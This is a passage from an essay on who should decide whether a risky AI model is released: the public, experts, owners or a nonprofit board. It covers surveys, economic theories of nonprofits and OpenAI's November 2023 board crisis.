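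National borders add another problem, because the pandemic would spread everywhere, but an American election gives a say to at most about 4% of the people at risk. Warren notes that the all-affected principle often conflicts with the standard view of political inclusion, in which people get a vote because they belong to a state. When the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the people it shut out had no vote on the officials who did it. A treaty could give foreigners an indirect say through their own governments, but their influence would be weak, especially if those governments have little bargaining power or ignore them.

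Taken literally, the first premise can't be satisfied, because nobody can consult people who don't exist yet. A release that caused extinction would also prevent them from ever existing. The best substitute is a trustee who speaks for them, but living people would appoint the trustee, and nobody could check the trustee's claims. One trustee might insist that future people would forbid any risk of extinction, while another might insist that they would be grateful for an earlier end to cancer.

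Ordinary products are the best counterexample to the argument. Companies sold the first cars without a public vote, and cars kill many people who never bought one. If the chance of the pandemic is 1 in 1,000, which is between the two extreme estimates, each person's risk of dying in it is 1 in 100,000, roughly a tenth of an average American's risk of dying on the road in a year. So unless car makers wronged every pedestrian, the first premise is too strong.

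A defender of the argument can answer that people do have a say over cars, because they elect the legislators who set speed limits, safety standards and compensation rules. Car crashes also happen separately, so a society can learn from the early ones, compensate the victims and change the rules. The pandemic would concentrate its deaths in one event that nobody could insure against or undo. This answer works, but it supports only the narrower conclusion that people at risk should have a say in the rules for releases whose worst outcome nobody could repair, without needing to vote on each model. That conclusion is much harder to reject, and it fits the test of acting in time, because a legislature can settle a rule years before anyone has to apply it.

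*The Right to AI* (2025) makes a broader claim for public participation, partly because AI systems affect who gets a loan or a university place. Those effects are good reasons for the public to have a say in how banks and universities use AI, but not by themselves in whether a developer may release a general model, since a legislature can regulate the bank directly.

### The argument from expertise

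The rival argument starts from the cost of getting the answer wrong:

1. The people most likely to judge a release correctly should decide it.
2. The developer's researchers are the most likely to judge it correctly.
3. So they should decide.

The argument for letting engineers decide has some merit. Passengers don't vote on whether a wing will hold, and they would be less safe if they did. The developer's researchers may have spent months with the medical model, while most voters will never read a test report. If the public's mistake would kill 200,000 patients, it seems perverse to allow it for the sake of good procedure.

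The second premise is weaker than it looks, because a company's staff may be experts on the model but not on how a virus spreads or how quickly regulators approve drugs. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) also warns that when providers assess their own systems, the results depend partly on the providers' appetite for risk and their attitudes towards the people affected. It argues that elected policymakers and the people affected should make the major value choices in an inclusive democratic process.

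The philosopher David Estlund argues that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because being right about a matter doesn't make someone anyone's boss. In the medical case, an expert can say that the chance of a pandemic is 1 in 500. At that chance, release would cause 160,000 expected deaths and save 200,000 lives, but no virologist can tell a parent whether a small gain on average justifies a small chance of 80 million deaths.

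*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reports that a majority of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey, so the figure deserves some caution. But the question is useful because it separates experts' estimates of the risk from their willingness to accept it, and two experts with the same estimate could give opposite answers.

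As a compromise, the public could set the tolerable risk and experts could judge whether a model exceeds it, but this would also require a rule for when the experts disagree. Suppose voters choose a limit of 1 in 1,000. The worried specialists estimate the medical model's risk at ten times the limit, and the relaxed ones estimate it at a tenth of the limit. Without a rule for resolving the disagreement, whoever picks the specialists would decide whether the model is released, whatever limit the public had chosen.

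*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle to AI. The principle would justify regulation against the worst outcomes even without conclusive evidence, so the specialists' disagreement would be no excuse for going ahead. But somebody first has to decide that a possible pandemic counts as a catastrophe and the near-certain deaths of 200,000 patients don't. This is another value judgement that experts have no special authority to make.

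### The argument from ownership

The developer's simplest claim is that it built the model:

1. Owners may do what they like with their property if they don't violate anyone's rights.
2. The company owns the model.
3. Releasing the model violates nobody's rights, because customers choose to use it.
4. So the company may release it.

This argument is strongest as a presumption. Most new products are harmless, nobody can foresee all their uses, and a society that made inventors ask permission first would have fewer inventions. The presumption should hold for a slightly better translation program.

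The third premise fails for the medical model because the people who might die in the pandemic include billions who never agreed to the risk. Robert Nozick, one of the strongest philosophical defenders of property, observed that owning a knife doesn't entitle anyone to leave it in another person's chest. The company can reply that it hasn't stabbed anyone, only created a risk. But if creating a risk never violates rights, the company may gamble with 80 million lives as long as no pandemic results. A rule that every risk violates rights would go too far the other way, since it would forbid driving to work.

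A reasonable middle position allows people to impose a risk if they could compensate the victims, as drivers can through insurance. The company doesn't meet this condition, because even if it were worth $1 trillion and sold everything, it could offer only $12,500 for each death.

Ownership gives stronger support to *withholding* a model. A company doesn't usually owe strangers its product, so Anthropic needed nobody's permission to keep Claude Mythos Preview from general release. But this right has limits. Many countries' patent laws let the government license a medicine to other manufacturers without the owner's consent, and the 200,000 patients could ask for a similar rule for AI models. *The Right to AI* also questions how completely a developer owns its model, since it argues that people should have a say partly because they produce the data.

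### Answering the people harmed

Whoever decides the medical case should be able to justify the choice to the people it harms. If the company releases the model, they could include a mother in Lagos who loses her son to the pandemic. If the company holds it back, they could include a man in Ohio who loses his wife to a disease that an earlier treatment would have cured.

The directors of a nonprofit could tell the mother, if it were true, that none of them made money from the release and that their mission covered her son as much as any American. That is a better answer than most companies could give. But if the board selects its own members, the directors were chosen by their predecessors, and neither she nor the man in Ohio can vote them out.

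Customers would have much less to say. Each could point out that the model was useful and that one subscription made no difference. They accepted a risk for themselves but had no right to accept it for the mother's son. They could tell the man in Ohio only that they would have bought the model if the company had offered it, because customers can't force a sale.

Elected officials could tell him that he had a vote, that the legislature set the rule in advance, and that he can help remove them at the next election. This is a serious answer even if he voted for the other side, though it doesn't excuse officials who misread the tests. They can't say any of this to the mother, so she may get a better explanation from a board with a duty to all of humanity than from a foreign government, but neither gives her any power.

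### What the public says it wants

Several pollsters have asked who should control AI. Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about disputes over safety for its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), and Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) covers a May poll of 1,002 registered voters. Vigers and Lall report a national Gallup survey in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. The University of Pennsylvania questioned 1,330 adults in February and March for Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic (2026), which has an obvious interest in the subject, published the largest survey, a YouGov survey of 51,993 people aged 16 and over from late 2025. Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) covers a November 2024 survey of 3,513 British adults.

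| Survey | Question | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verasight | Who should have the final say in safety disputes? | Government 49%, AI companies 15%, not sure 35% |
| Vigers and Lall | Who should create the rules? (answers overlap) | Government 54%, companies together 53%, each company for itself 16% |
| Fox News | Who should have a great deal of responsibility? (answers overlap) | Tech industry 54%, federal government 51%, states 39% |
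| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Which level of government should lead on regulation? | Federal 52%, states 15%, not sure 33% |
| Anthropic | Whom do you trust to make decisions about AI? (answers overlap) | Independent experts 43%, federal government 20%, AI companies 15% |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Who should be most responsible for safe use? (answers overlap) | Independent regulator 58%, developers 58% |

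Poll answers depend heavily on the wording. When people can name more than one body, they name companies about as often as government. When Verasight made them choose, more than three times as many chose government, even though only the option for companies came with a reason ("since they understand the technology better than regulators"). Support for government was almost the same in both parties, at 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans, but over a third of all respondents weren't sure. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation.

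Support for a power to stop releases is stronger. In the same survey, 81% wanted the federal government to have authority to block a system "if it is found to pose a risk", and 88% of the British sample thought it important that government or regulators could stop a product that poses a risk of serious harm. Both questions are about cases where the risk has already been established, but in the medical case specialists can't agree on the risk.

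Americans would give this power to a government they don't trust much. In the February survey behind Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly (The Next Web, 2026). As the title indicates, Democrats have become the more sceptical party on government regulation, which suggests that some people's answers depended on who is in office. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) also found less trust in the federal government than in AI companies, but it asked who would use AI responsibly rather than who would regulate or develop it.

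These answers are less contradictory than they look, because people may prefer a government they can vote out to a more competent company they can't. They also seem to want someone else to do the testing. In the Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, compared with 48% for government and 37% for each company.

None of these surveys posed the medical dilemma. Gallup came closest. In its survey, 80% favoured keeping rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, and 9% favoured maximum speed, but Gallup didn't tell respondents that anyone might die because of the delay. People do care about the benefits. In Anthropic's survey, 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, more than chose any other benefit.

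None of these survey results concerns a nonprofit board that controls a developer, so they can't show whether people would accept one. The surveys also leave out nearly everyone at risk, and attitudes elsewhere may be quite different. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that Southeast Asians trust their own governments to regulate AI more than Europeans and North Americans do. Giving an opinion in a survey also isn't the same as consenting. Half of the British sample said they didn't feel represented in decisions about AI, and answering a survey didn't give them that representation.

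### Experiments in public input

Developers have tried to involve the public more directly. In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in a "democratic process for deciding what rules AI systems should follow" (*Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (January 2024) reported that OpenAI had funded ten teams out of nearly 1,000 applicants.

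The Collective Dialogues team found that people were more willing to trust a process that combined AI with other steps, such as experts selecting the clauses or a final democratic vote. According to Rappler, 85% of its participants supported a clause requiring regular updates to the chosen policy. Taking part made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI. This is modest evidence that these matters are not too technical for ordinary people, though people who have just spent hours on a task may be inclined to think they did it well.

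The grants didn't cover decisions about releasing models. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that they were limited to model behaviour, and OpenAI later described its next step as using outside input to train and shape its models. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, also from 2023, had the same limit. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results. Participants could ask for a more impartial chatbot, but they could not stop Anthropic from releasing one.

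A British trial came a little closer, because members of the public judged whether a service should use a product. Nesta, an innovation charity, held workshops on Magic Notes, an AI tool for social care. TechRound reports that 74% of participants thought the tool's benefits outweighed its risks after discussing and testing it. But this was a consultation about one tool with a narrow purpose.

None of these trials governed the release of a powerful model. Developers have good reason to start with a chatbot's behaviour, because they can soon revise it and consulting the public loses them little money. A trial on release would have to give participants power that a company would mind losing. It could ask a few hundred randomly chosen people from several countries to hear specialists debate a case like the medical model, then set the highest acceptable risk and decide how to handle disputed risk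 estimates. The developer would have to promise in advance to follow their decisions.

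## Why a nonprofit might be trusted with safety, and why it might not

Nobody has yet given a panel of citizens the power to stop a release, but OpenAI's nonprofit has the legal right to do so. Since 1980, economists have had a theory of why people might trust an organisation without owners more than one with owners. They devised it for nursing homes and hospitals, so its assumptions need checking before anyone applies it to AI.

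### Buyers who can't judge the product

In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann set out a theory of why people might trust a nonprofit. Suppose a family pays for a grandmother's place in a nursing home. They want the staff to treat her kindly at night, but no relative is there to see, and she may not remember the next morning. The family can't write a contract that covers every kindness, or prove in court that one was missing, so an owner could cut the night staff and keep the savings. Hansmann called this problem contract failure.

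A nonprofit nursing home can also cut its night staff, but the law bars the people who control it from taking the savings as profit. They have less reason to cheat, and a family that knows this may choose the nonprofit even if it can't tell a good home from a bad one. Much of the argument's appeal is that it doesn't depend on nonprofit managers being kinder than anyone else.

The theory has gaps. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025), by law professors Cathy Hwang and Dorothy Lund, points out that nonprofits also control Carlsberg and Hershey, although anyone can judge a beer or a chocolate bar by trying it. In *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (1982), Ira Ellman objected that Hansmann treated donors and customers alike. A donor to famine relief pays for food that someone else eats and so can't check the delivery, whereas a customer at least receives the service. Most people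 whom an unsafe AI model could harm are neither donors nor customers.

### A commitment to weaker incentives

*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) presents a model in which even a completely selfish founder might set up an organisation that stops them taking the profits.

The founder collects a price *P* in advance and then chooses a level of quality *q*, which costs *c(q)* to provide. Each extra point of quality costs more than the last. Every point short of perfect also costs the founder an amount *b*, in lost reputation or a bad conscience. A for-profit founder keeps every dollar saved, so they improve quality only until the next point would cost more than *b*:

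*c′(q) = b.*

Here *c′(q)* is the cost of one more small improvement. A nonprofit founder can enjoy the surplus only as perquisites, such as a better office or longer holidays, and these are worth a fraction *d* of what they cost. Saving a dollar on quality is then worth only *d* dollars to the founder, who stops improving at a later point:

*d × c′(q) = b.*

Because *d* is less than 1, the nonprofit provides higher quality. Buyers expect this and pay more.

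In an invented example, a nursing home's quality runs from 0 to 10, and a year's care costs half the square of the quality level, in thousands of dollars. For the founder, the harm to reputation or conscience from each missing point is as bad as losing $4,000, and perks are worth half their price. Families would pay $100,000 for perfect care and $10,000 less for each point they expect to be missing.

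| | For-profit | Nonprofit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality chosen | 4 | 8 |
| Price families pay | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Cost of care | $8,000 | $32,000 |
| Surplus | $32,000 | $48,000 |
| Value of the surplus to the founder | $32,000 | $24,000 |
| Cost to the founder of missing quality | $24,000 | $8,000 |
| Founder's net gain | $8,000 | $16,000 |

The selfish founder does twice as well by giving up the right to profits. But if families would pay $200,000 for perfect care, with the same deductions, the for-profit founder gains $108,000 and the nonprofit founder only $66,000, because taking that much money in benefits like office furniture is worth far less to the founder than taking it in cash. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit.

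The commitment also fails if the founder can collect the higher price as a nonprofit and then convert to a for-profit. Glaeser and Shleifer knew of abuses, but thought the commitment was fairly credible in America because the law restricts what a converted organisation may do with the profits.

There is some direct evidence that nonprofits give managers weaker financial incentives. SIOE, an academic society for the economics of institutions, describes a comparison by Ballou and Weisbrod which found that nonprofit hospitals relied more on salary and less on bonuses to pay their chief executives than for-profit hospitals did. But a manager with a weaker motive to cut corners doesn't necessarily run a better hospital.

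### What changes when the product is an AI model

Safety fits the theory's first requirement very well. A customer can soon tell whether a model writes good code, but can't tell whether it would help a stranger make a pathogen. If contract failure justifies nonprofit nursing homes, it should apply at least as strongly to AI safety.

However, the founder in the example chose the quality of care and so knows how good it is, while an AI developer often doesn't know how dangerous its system is. Removing the motive to cheat makes a developer less likely to bury a bad test result, but it doesn't help when the test missed the danger. Nonprofit status also can't make an unconcerned founder care. If *b* is zero in the model, both founders provide no quality.

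The theory's second requirement is that the harm falls on buyers, but the worst AI risks fall mostly on other people. Suppose families pay $100,000 regardless of the quality of care, as customers might for a useful model that endangers others. The nonprofit founder still chooses quality 8 and the for-profit founder 4, since both choose after they have been paid. But the for-profit founder now gains $68,000 and the nonprofit founder $26,000. So the nonprofit form could still protect people who aren't customers, but a selfish founder would never adopt it, and one who already had would want to abandon it. An altruistic founder would have to choose the form, and something other than the market, most obviously the law, would have to keep it in place.

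This fits OpenAI's history fairly well. It began as a nonprofit that lived on donations, the setting where Glaeser and Shleifer most expect to find nonprofits, and it added a for-profit arm when it needed much more money. In their model, donations dry up as an organisation finds other income, because donors see that their gifts no longer make much difference to how it behaves. The part of OpenAI's mission statement that came closest to stating their theory was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which was among the words OpenAI cut in its 2024 tax filing, according to Bizz Buzz's *From nonprofit idealism to corporate power*.

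The argument fits OpenAI least well where it relies on the ban on distributing profits. The ban applies to the OpenAI Foundation, but the Foundation controls a company that can pay profits to its shareholders, including staff. A dollar of profit is worth a full dollar to an engineer with shares, so *d* is 1 for many of the people who build and test the models. The soft incentives therefore affect the company only to the extent that the board can enforce its decisions.

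The Foundation's directors may have a strong financial incentive to release a model. Suppose that holding it back costs the company $10 billion in value. With the 26% stake it had when OpenAI restructured, the Foundation would lose $2.6 billion that it could have spent on medical research. A selfish manager would care less about that money because it could only buy perks such as a nicer office, but a director who badly wants to cure diseases may value it in full. Better charitable plans therefore give the Foundation more to gain from releasing the model.

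Eldar and Ørberg (2025), in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, propose that legal reforms focus less on directors' independence from donors or founders and more on their independence from investors with an economic interest in the for-profit subsidiary. This would help with directors who own shares, or whose friends do, but it wouldn't address the Foundation's own stake, which gives even directors who own no shares a reason to care about the share price.

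### A board that nobody can dismiss

An ordinary company's shareholders have a financial reason to monitor its board, and they can vote out a lazy one or sell to a bidder who will. Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, observes that nonprofits have no comparable check, since only the board oversees the managers and the board rarely answers to anyone outside. He predicts that many nonprofits will come to resemble workers' cooperatives, which serve the people who work there, unless competition prevents it. At an AI developer, this would mean that the board gradually adopted its researchers' view of what was safe and worth building, even with no owner pressing for profit.

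Hwang and Lund reply that the long economic success of nonprofit businesses is evidence against the view that only shareholders can discipline managers. They argue that a purpose people believe in can partly replace shareholder oversight, because employees who share it need less supervision. This is a fair answer to the charge that nonprofits waste money. It is less reassuring about safety, because a business can be efficient and popular with its staff but still be wrong about the risk of a pandemic.

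A nonprofit's purpose can also be too vague to hold its board to account. If a charity exists to run a school and the school closes, everyone can see that it has failed. OpenAI's mission can justify either releasing a model or delaying it, so an outsider will struggle to show that the board chose wrongly. For the same reason, nobody can sensibly pay the directors by results. A release rule with a measurable threshold would help because it would be clear whether the board had broken it, but the rule would cover only the risks that someone had thought to include.

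Nonprofit boards also commonly choose their own successors. This protects a mission from investors, who can't vote in friendlier directors, and it can preserve a founder's intentions for a very long time. It also preserves mistakes. If a cautious board becomes unwilling to act, or loses a dispute and has to accept less cautious replacements, the directors then in place will choose the next ones.

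### The argument that the mission will drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the way market pressure makes companies shed their social commitments "amoral drift". Suppose a clean company has a million small shareholders, and a bidder who would make it dirtier offers each of them $100 more than their shares are worth. One shareholder would pay $10,000 to prevent the damage, but her chance of deciding the outcome is perhaps 1 in 10,000. Refusing is therefore worth only $1 to her, so she takes the $100, and the other shareholders do the same. Managers who expect such a bid may make the company dirtier themselves to keep their jobs.

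Nonprofit control is a good defence against this, because a bidder can't buy the right to appoint the board. Hart and Zingales list boards modelled on charitable foundations among the remedies.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic defended themselves against the wrong people. Startups can't pay scarce researchers and suppliers of computing power entirely in cash, so they also offer them shares or the chance to invest. These "superstakeholders", as the note calls them, want profit as much as any shareholder does, and they can cripple the company by leaving. OpenAI's valuation in sales of employee shares rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, so by early 2024 many of its staff had a lot of money at stake. When the board dismissed Altman, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, an investor that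 also supplied OpenAI's computers, and the board gave way.

The note considers paying staff in shares that depend on safety. An engineer might receive 1,000 shares after three years if the company met its safety goals and 600 if it didn't. But somebody has to measure safety, and a board that has already drifted from the safety mission will be tempted to award everyone the full 1,000. Some dangers would also appear long after the three years. The company could instead borrow through bonds that it needn't repay if it keeps to its social goals, and pay staff in cash. This would work if enough lenders were willing to give up repayment for a good cause, which is doubtful according to the note.

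The employees' motives are less clear than this argument requires, and the note acknowledges that its account of events at OpenAI is speculative. A researcher who believed that Altman was the best person to carry out the mission would also have threatened to resign, with or without shares. Scarce staff can also use their power to push for safety. Former OpenAI employees worried about safety founded Anthropic, and a developer that expected its best people to leave over a reckless release would have a commercial reason to be careful. Still, a board that wants to withhold a profitable model probably has to assume that much of its staff will lose money as a result.

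Roberto Tallarita, a law professor, reached an even less hopeful conclusion a few weeks after the OpenAI crisis. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), he argued that even creative governance structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive" because developers need such large investments. He thought that if AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to shut it down. Board Agenda quotes his view that corporate governance can help "in the transitional phase" but can't replace government in the long run.

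His point about pulling the plug is strongest against a board that waits for a disaster. A board that refuses to release a model, or to let staff use it, acts before anyone has lost control. But it can't stop another developer, which is the better reason to think a nonprofit could never be enough. That reason supports having government rules as well as a nonprofit board, but it doesn't settle whether the board does any good before those rules exist.

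### The argument that the board will do too much

Most critics fear that mission-minded directors will be too weak. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, are at least as worried that these directors will do too much. They call them "agents without principals" because nobody can replace them or pay them to get the mission right.

Their main case is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream company in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the "social mission". For about twenty years the two sides settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew its Israeli licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions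 of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. Unilever then gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to go on selling the ice cream permanently, although the directors had wanted those sales to end.

Fried and Reiter think that the OpenAI board's actions in 2023 also backfired, because safety-minded researchers later left to start companies that could compete with OpenAI. They predict that few firms will choose such boards in future unless investors can remove the guardians, as a large enough majority of investors can at Anthropic.

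Their warning is useful because a board can believe sincerely in a mission and still damage it. But the warning rests on only two failures, one of which came after two decades without serious conflict. They concede that harm to investors doesn't by itself show that such an arrangement has failed, since it is meant to sacrifice profit when the mission requires it. The comparison also understates the stakes for the public. If an ice-cream board overreacts, its owner loses money for no good reason. If an AI board wrongly delays a model, its investors lose money and patients may die, but a board that wrongly fails to raise an alarm could do far more harm. A society might reasonably accept several false alarms from a board that was also likely to raise a true one.

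### Hospitals and nursing homes

Researchers have compared nonprofit and for-profit care providers for decades. Nursing homes are a good place to test whether nonprofit status protects people who can't judge quality. Glaeser and Shleifer cite work by the economist Burton Weisbrod suggesting that for-profit homes used more sedatives, a cheap way to keep residents quiet.

The broadest summary is a systematic review of 82 studies, *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore et al., 2009). All statistically significant comparisons favoured nonprofits in 40 studies and for-profits in three. The rest were mixed. In the pooled results, nonprofit homes had about 11% more or better-qualified staffing and about 9% lower odds of pressure ulcers (bedsores). Differences in the use of physical restraints and in failed government inspections also favoured nonprofits, but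 were small enough to be due to chance.

Almost all of this evidence is observational. Families who visit often and complain loudly may prefer nonprofit homes, and their relatives might have received better care anywhere. Even so, the findings consistently favor nonprofit homes, as Hansmann would have predicted.

Hospitals show a smaller difference. A 2002 systematic review by Devereaux and colleagues combined 15 studies of about 26,000 hospitals and 38 million patients, and found a 2% higher risk of death in private for-profit hospitals. If 100 of every 1,000 patients died in the nonprofits, about 102 would die in the for-profits. Two more deaths matter, but few patients would notice the gap, and differences between the patients could account for some of it. Glaeser and Shleifer mention studies that struggled to find any difference in observable quality. They suggest that nonprofits may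 be better in ways researchers can't measure, since both kinds of hospital compete on the quality that can be measured. This explanation may be true, but it makes the theory hard to disprove.

Mark Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, tested motives more directly. Around 1990, California began paying much more to hospitals that treated a large share of poor patients. If nonprofits cared less about money than for-profits did, they should have reacted less to the new payments. Duggan found that they reacted just as strongly. Both kinds of private hospital drew these patients away from public hospitals, and the nonprofits saved the extra money instead of spending it on better care. This is the most worrying hospital result for anyone hoping a nonprofit will resist a large commercial opportunity. It is also better evidence than a simple comparison, because Duggan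 compared the same hospitals before and after the rules changed.

Hospitals that convert from nonprofit to for-profit offer another test, since only their ownership changes. Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) compared 237 American hospitals that converted between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar ones that didn't. The converted hospitals improved their profit margins by 2.2 percentage points, against 0.4 for the others, but their patients were no more likely to die. Perhaps those nonprofits were already behaving like businesses, or perhaps regulators, doctors and insurers prevented the worst shortcuts. But *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* cites cases in which private equity funds converted nonprofit hospitals and care got worse.

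The same essay cites a 2025 study of hospital ownership by Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, in which about 0.9% of for-profit hospitals closed each year, compared with about 0.2% of nonprofits. Staying open through bad years makes a hospital valuable to its town, but it wouldn't necessarily make an AI developer safer.

Hospitals are in some ways an easier test of nonprofit status than AI companies. Their nurses don't hold shares, a nonprofit hospital has no outside shareholders, and the people it harms are its own patients, whose families can complain and sue. If nonprofit status makes only a modest difference there, it seems unlikely to make a large one at OpenAI by weakening financial incentives alone. Unlike most hospital boards, the Foundation also has an explicit right to stop a dangerous product for safety reasons, but the hospital studies can't show how much this adds.

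### Companies that foundations own

The arrangement at OpenAI, in which a nonprofit controls a business with outside investors, is more common in northern Europe. Denmark has about 1,400 enterprise foundations, nonprofits that own businesses. According to figures cited in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, they account for 5–10% of the country's economic activity, and the companies they control make up over 70% of its stock market's value. Much of that value comes from Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy.

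Henry Hansmann, who developed the contract-failure theory, and Steen Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies perform about as well as companies owned by investors. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and colleagues report that Danish foundation-owned companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer than others. Founders may be more likely to leave a company to a foundation if it is already solid, which would explain some of the difference in survival. Still, the results are evidence against the fear that a business without profit-seeking owners must decay.

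They offer much less evidence about whether a foundation can make a company give up profit. Eldar and Ørberg distinguish businesses that a nonprofit controls for income from those it controls to keep them to its mission. Novo Nordisk belongs mostly to the first group. Its foundation funds medical research and other good causes from the company's earnings, so it shares the other shareholders' interest in profit. Fried and Reiter make the same point about Hershey, whose controlling trust needs cash for a school. The school's pupils benefit when Hershey sells more chocolate, whereas OpenAI's mission may require it to sell less of its own products.

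The Harvard note reports that these foundations resist commercial capture better when their directors are somewhat separate from the company's managers, and this may apply to OpenAI too. OpenAI has little of that separation, because its company directors also sit on the Foundation's board. The note also reports that foundation-owned firms do well when the foundation's directors feel like owners. It is not obvious how a director can feel like the company's owner while keeping a distance from it, and a board responsible for safety might need its own technical advisers more than either distance or a sense of ownership.

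There are hardly any cases to study of a foundation enforcing a mission against profit. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia all have controllers committed to a mission, but Fried and Reiter note that none of them has outside investors. Patagonia can therefore make fewer jackets without answering to shareholders who expect a return, while a frontier AI developer that trained fewer models would soon have to justify the decision to the people paying for its data centres. Fried and Reiter found only three companies with both outside investors and guardians whose mission conflicted sharply with profit from the start, namely Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

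## Formal control and real control: OpenAI's board in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit used their legal right to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later they agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The board still had the legal right to dismiss a chief executive, but these directors couldn't make the dismissal last.

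Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". Similarly, formal control of an AI company is the legal right to make decisions such as dismissing directors or stopping a release. Real control is the practical ability to enforce a decision that others oppose.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, formal and real control differ when subordinates know more than their superior. The superior can always overrule them, but if she knows little about the options, she does better to accept their recommendation than to pick blindly. Suppose managers bring a board ten big decisions a year and the directors, who have other jobs, have time to understand two. The directors decide those two and approve what the managers recommend on the other eight, so the managers have real control over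 eight decisions they have no legal right to make.

In the model, managers who disagree with the board also tell it less, because a well-informed board may overrule them. Suppose a manager gets on average 40% of what he wants when the board knows enough to choose for itself, but gets his favourite plan 70% of the time when it doesn't. He gains by keeping quiet. If the directors agreed with him so closely that their choices gave him 90% of what he wanted, he would gain by sharing what he knew. The right to overrule managers can therefore leave a board less informed, unless it has its own sources of information.

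A board enforces a mission when it makes the company follow it despite the sacrifices involved and the objections of those who run the company. Approving a delay that everyone wants follows the mission without enforcing it. Enforcement takes real control, which even a well-informed board can lack if the company's staff are able to leave. That ability was decisive at OpenAI, but Aghion and Tirole mention it only in passing, when they note that subordinates may need the option to quit if a superior's decision would hurt them badly.

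### The board's powers under the 2019 structure

OpenAI set up its for-profit company, OpenAI LP, in March 2019 because it expected to spend billions of dollars on computing power and staff. According to OpenAI (2019), the nonprofit's board controlled the company, whose primary duty was to advance the aims of the Charter. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that this duty came before their own financial stake, and the paperwork began with this warning in a large purple box.

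Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

The structure also capped profits. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected later caps to be lower. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now".

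A profit cap does little to weaken the profit motive of an investor still far below it. If a $10 million stake has grown to $50 million and a cautious decision would cut it to $30 million, an investor with a $1 billion cap still loses the full $20 million. The cap was mainly meant for a future in which AGI made the company extraordinarily rich. Before then, early investors had much the same reason to want growth as investors in any other startup.

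By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman ran the company with Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These three held no shares in OpenAI, and with Sutskever's vote they had a majority.

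### Five days in November

On Friday, November 17, the four directors announced that Altman would leave his job and the board. OpenAI (2023) said this was because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job, but it gave no example. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and said that Brockman would lose the chairmanship but keep his role at the company. Brockman quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) mentions reports of three more departures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

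Some of the best evidence about the next few days comes from 2026, when many of those involved testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury rejected (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Few of the witnesses were neutral. Murati and Sutskever had both left to found their own AI companies, and Sutskever still owned OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion.

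Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her as saying OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". According to *The CEO is O̶u̶t̶ In*, she pushed for Altman's return while she was interim chief executive. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

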